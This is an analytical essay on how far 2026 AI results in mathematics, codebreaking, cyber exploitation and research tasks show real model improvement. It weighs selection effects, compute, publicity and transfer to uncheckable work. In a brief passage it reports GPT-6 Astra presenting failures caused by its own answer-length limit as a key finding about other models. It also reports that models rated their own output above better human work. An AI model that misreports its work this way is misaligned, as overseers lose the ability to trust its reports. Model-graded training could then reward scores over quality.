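Jaff had spent months trying to get other models to solve an important cipher before Claude Fable 5.1 solved the Cyphral Distich, but reports no trial of older models on the Distich with the same instructions. Jaff also thinks other leading models might solve it. The result shows what Fable 5.1 can do, but is weak evidence that earlier models could not have solved the Distich. To show an improvement, a tester should run older models with the same prompt, tools and budget, and publish the full conversation so readers can see any hints from people.

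### Easy targets

A famous-sounding problem may have stayed open for 50 years because hardly anyone tried to solve it. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's warning that Erdős's problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude".

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed as open in an online catalogue of Erdős's questions. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Aletheia's own checker kept 212 answers, and mathematicians could clearly mark 200 of those as right or wrong. They found 63 technically correct, but 50 of the 63 answered a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended. For eight of the other 13, the literature already contained a solution.

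That left five apparently new results, fewer than 1 percent of the problems tried. Feng and colleagues had counted nine before they searched the literature more thoroughly. They judged that none of the five would merit a research paper on its own. A less careful team could have announced 63 solved problems, all with correct proofs.

A report should explain who chose the problems, whether they chose them before seeing the results, and how thorough the search for existing solutions was. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked the 68 problems in advance for their difficulty and interest.

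### Unreported failures

Readers hear about successes far more often than failures. In January, Tao (2026) pointed to a new database that recorded both, and put the true success rate of AI tools on Erdős's problems at only about 1 or 2 percent. With more than 600 problems still open, that rate was enough to produce a steady supply of successes to report.

The number of solved problems can also rise without the model improving. A model that solves 1 percent of the problems it tries will solve about six out of 600. If ten times as many people use it the next month and try it on 6,000 similar problems, it will solve about 60 and will seem to have improved dramatically.

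Reporting every problem tried prevents this confusion. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives the full record for AlphaEvolve, an AI system that mathematicians tried on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. OpenAI also reported how many problems its model had attempted in producing the 722 manuscripts.

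Even an accurate count can mislead if the rules for counting change. Astra's official score on the Erdős benchmark was two out of 68. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark shows that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. But that total includes solutions by anyone, with any budget and any number of attempts. The increase reflects substantial mathematical progress, but no model had scored 17 under the benchmark's rules.

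### Progress between releases

Outsiders see a company's progress mainly when it releases a model. Suppose an internal model gains two points a month on a test, and the company releases a version every six months. The public will see a 12-point jump twice a year, although the model improved steadily inside the company.

Scientific American reports that in February's First Proof round, companies' internal efforts vastly outperformed their public models. Those efforts may also have used more computing and more human help, so better models may not explain the whole gap. Outsiders can't tell whether progress was sudden unless a company publishes dated results for its earlier internal versions on the same problems.

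### Why a threshold can matter anyway

A jump that disappears under a different score can still matter to the people who use the answer. A five-digit sum with four correct digits is wrong, and a proposed 130-digit factor with one wrong digit does not divide RSA-260. For someone who needs a complete 50-step solution, the rise from 8 to 61 percent is a real change, however little the reliability of each step improved.

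The score with partial credit is more useful for prediction. Someone who saw a model's error rate per step fall from 10 to 5 percent could expect about 28 percent of 50-step solutions to succeed once the rate halved again, to 2.5 percent. So a large change in what a model can finish may be both real and predictable.

When an answer is easy to check, even a low success rate can be enough. If each try has a 1-in-11 chance of success, 32 independent tries have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success. A mathematician with a proof checker, or an attacker who can test a recovered key, needs only one try to work.

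One success also solves a problem permanently, even if other attempts fail. Epoch AI published Astra's extra solutions, although they did not count towards its score, because a solution is interesting "however it was obtained". One of them settled a question that Erdős first asked in 1931, about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of the largest number in a doubling sequence of the same length. Astra found a counterexample in two of its four attempts, and one was enough to disprove the conjecture.

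## What do the advances of 2026 show about the models?

A counterexample disproves a conjecture however many attempts it took, but it is little evidence of how much the model that found it has improved. People give four main explanations for this year's results. All four can be partly true, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it were the main one |
|---|---|
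| Models have become better researchers | New models beat old ones on the same budget, even without a ready-made method |
| Models search widely and keep trying | Successes come where ideas are cheap to test, and older models do as well with enough attempts |
| Companies use more computing and better engineering | Results improve with spending, and models that cost the same perform about equally |
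| Companies publicise their best cases | Gains shrink or disappear when outsiders choose the tests |

### Have models become better researchers?

TasteVal is the most direct test of research ability because every model gets the same problems, the same coding agent and 40 hours on one GPU. Sherburn compared how efficiently 20 models released since 2023 used their computing time. For the leading models, efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

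The models' final scores relative to the experts' show no such acceleration, having doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The two measures can differ this much because the last improvements to a solution often take the longest. Suppose an expert gets 90 percent of the way to a final score in 10 hours and needs another 30 for the rest. A model that gets 90 percent of the way in 40 hours has used four times as much computing as the expert did to get that far, so its efficiency is 0.25. A model that matches the expert's final score in 40 hours has an efficiency of 1, which is four times as high, though its score is only 11 percent higher. Some of the recent acceleration may come from this effect.

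The experiments were rarely original. Sherburn had another model, Claude Fable 5.0, label 540 of the solutions that models chose to submit. All of their components had already been published, as had those of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. They combined published techniques in 72 percent of their submissions, modified a published technique in 8 percent and followed an existing recipe in the rest. A 40-hour project on one GPU may leave little room for invention. The strange code in the Unique Games proof is better evidence that models can find ideas that specialists had not tried.

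Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. If two identical training runs can differ by two points, a one-point gain may be luck. In the strongest human runs, the experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored gains smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied.

### How much comes from searching and not giving up?

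After Claude solved the Cyphral Distich, Schneier wrote that the result fitted what he had said about AI in mathematics: "It's good at things that involve lots of searching and testing." This describes many of the year's successes. A codebreaker can test a proposed rule by seeing whether it produces English, and Lean can test a proof without a human reader.

Wide search also finds easy problems that people have neglected. TechRadar's *Is it suspicious that such an obvious thing wasn't discovered* reports that the letter from Napoleon's time lay ignored in an online archive when Carter Church decided to try it. Jaff let Claude look for a promising cipher, within limits, instead of assigning it the Distich. OpenAI's mathematics model tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372.

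Some searches were very large. A commenter on Schneier's post wrote that, according to OpenAI, about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If they all worked the whole time, that is about 100 years of work for a single agent.

But persistence helps only if some of the ideas are good, and GPT-6 Astra failed to solve most of the FrontierMath Erdős problems even after repeated attempts.

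TasteVal also suggests that persistence is partly an ability that newer models have gained, and not just a result of letting them run for longer. Older models had the same 40 hours, but they often got stuck on their first solution and spent the remaining time adjusting its settings. The best human attempt matched the final score of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, in an estimated three hours. Only 21 percent of GPT-5's runs improved their solution after the first 30 hours, compared with 43 percent of Fable 5.1's.

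In an August essay, Schneier described models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". After the proofs of the autumn, that is hard to defend as a claim about solving difficult problems, but it may still be true of explaining a proof or deciding which problems are worth solving.

### How much comes from computing and engineering?

Companies use computing power to train models, to run them, and to test ideas for better ones. Using more for one of these purposes doesn't imply using more for the others.

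In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. He also writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had typically guessed higher. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many of the models took far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心.

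These figures count against the idea that Anthropic improved its models mainly by training them with ever more computing. But "most" allows for exceptions. A reply on LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that the statement would still be true if the Mythos and Fable models, which found the weakness in HAWK and read the Distich, had used more computing. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos followed the existing trend once one accounted for the time that had passed and a renewed ability to build larger models. So extra computing may have mattered most for the models that attracted the most attention.

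Wrong guesses about training also distort outside estimates of progress. Epoch AI combines models' scores with data on the computing used to train them to estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from computing and how much from better software. If older methods needed 10²⁶ operations to reach some score and a new model reaches it with 2 × 10²⁵, the new methods are five times as efficient. An outsider who wrongly believes the new model also used 10²⁶ operations will conclude that the methods haven't improved.

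Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits the rest of his account, because researchers have to run many experiments to find a better algorithm.

Spending more on running a model can help too, though the evidence from TasteVal is weak. When Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by 38 percent and the total cost by 53 percent. The plausible range for the change in efficiency runs from a 14 percent drop to more than a doubling, so chance could explain the rise.

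Engineering best explains the factoring records, since Weis factored RSA-896 with a known method on more than a thousand GPUs. But by Weis's account Claude adapted the software, so the model's ability contributed to the engineering. Making an old program run much faster is useful work, even though it involves no new mathematics.

### How much is publicity?

Companies choose which results to announce, so their announcements can make successes seem more common or more important than they are. This selection doesn't affect whether a verified result is correct. A factor of RSA-896 can be checked by division, and a sound proof checker won't accept a proof of a false theorem.

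Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of the publicity explanation, because Anthropic made a strong claim about a model that most people couldn't use. In April the company announced a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and to turn known flaws into working attacks. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who thought it "smells overhyped", because outsiders could not evaluate the model and the human role in its results was unclear.

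Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them on exploiting flaws, into one score and compared that score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Some people had reasonably concluded that the two models were about equal, because they had seen results for an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to selected organisations. Several tests were also too easy to separate the models, because both scored close to the maximum.

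Some of the evidence comes from outside Anthropic. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up over earlier leading models. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. The size of the lead is less certain, because part of it comes from a test that Anthropic designed and part from ExploitBench. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ExploitBench after someone rebuilt the test without historical flaws.

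The claim about finding flaws is harder to assess. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 2.4 times the 2025 average in April and 3.6 times in May. Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model to look for such flaws, so the increase may reflect a bigger search. Spending ten times as much on searches with an older model should also find more flaws. Measuring the improvement would require spending the same amount on both models to search the same software.

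The program curl allows something closer to such a comparison, because its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. This result isn't conclusive, because curl is only one program and was unusually well checked, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this work were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

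So outside evidence strongly supports one half of Anthropic's claim and weakly supports the other. If the announcement had been only publicity, the lead in exploiting flaws should have disappeared too.

### What do two laboratories' separate findings add?

Anthropic and OpenAI say they separately found the weaknesses they are withholding. An exceptional researcher or a lucky attempt could explain a finding at one company. But if luck alone gave each company a 5 percent chance of such a finding in a given year, both would have one in the same year only about once in 400 years. Two findings are unsurprising if the best models at both companies have the necessary ability.

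This calculation assumes that neither laboratory influenced the other, which outsiders can't check without the dates. Even a rumour that one had found something would have encouraged the other to look.

The published attacks on HAWK by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 are better evidence that the ability isn't limited to one company's models, because anyone can compare the mathematics. A human researcher got similar results, which suggests that specialists could also find such attacks, though the models may have done so sooner or with less work.

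Outsiders can't tell which of the four explanations in the table applies to the withheld findings, because they don't know who had the main ideas or how much work the findings took. The companies may have examined two schemes or two hundred, and may have needed hours of computing or months. Outsiders also can't test whether an older model would have succeeded on the same problem.

Unreleased models also make the public record out of date. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November. On Anthropic's own combined measure of ability, the November model is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest publicly available model in the comparison. Outsiders can see its combined score but can't check which abilities improved.

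Giving an outside group access helps only partly. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding by saying that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. Publishing everything would therefore have let more people examine the question, but might not have settled it.

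### Does skill on checkable problems carry over?

Most of the year's famous results come from problems whose solutions can be checked reliably, but most professional work can't be checked that way. For example, a program can't decide whether a report has picked out the most important finding or whether a chart is clear.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements that an employee would have to meet, but they stress that such work would still be rejected or sent back for changes. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so meeting 65 percent of them doesn't mean doing about two-thirds of the job.

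The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on answer length that was too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported this as a key finding about those models, although its own limit had caused the failures. A program that only rechecked the arithmetic would not have detected the mistake, because each step of the calculation could have been correct.

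*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 82 percent on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This gap suggests that benchmarks miss something that matters in this work. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt.

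Sherburn found something similar. On four TasteVal problems, the models lost access to the scoring program and had to judge their own progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half and Claude Opus 4.5's by 60 percent. With only four problems, chance could explain either drop. The human experts kept the scoring program, so the test doesn't show whether people would have coped better than the models without it.

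The best evidence that skills carry over comes from paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges compare each result with a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent originally matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 percent. In November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Better tools for the agents explain some of the rise. Access to an answer key can't explain any of it, because people judged the work.

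These projects are still easier to judge than much research. A client who orders a drawing of a house has described what it should show, but someone who plans a study has to decide what is worth finding out and may not learn for years whether the choice was good. Experts often disagree about such choices. In *TASTE*, Anthropic's test of research judgment, the best model did only slightly better than guessing.

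### Could training widen the gap?

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, so models get far more feedback on tasks that a program can check than on tasks that it can't. Models may improve at both kinds of task while the gap between them grows. If a model's success rate rises from 40 to 90 percent on checkable tasks and from 40 to 55 percent on the rest, skill has carried over to the less checkable tasks, but the two rates now differ by 35 points.

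The timing fits this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason before answering and more use of reinforcement learning. But the index is built from benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether models also improved faster at work without a clear check.

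Progress can be uneven even between subjects where programs can check the answers. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. If a lead in mathematics doesn't guarantee a lead in software engineering, it is even weaker evidence of good judgment about research.

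Some of this year's progress, though, seems to have come from pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, when models learn to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines 13 OpenAI models and finds that their loss at this stage has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Text prediction isn't limited to tasks with checkable answers, so improvements in pretraining could help with tasks whether or not their answers can be checked. However, OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which may not represent other kinds of writing.

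Using models as graders in training could supply some of the missing feedback. But Hong found that the models rated their own output above better work by people, so a model trained this way could score higher without getting closer to the standard that Epoch AI's staff have to meet.
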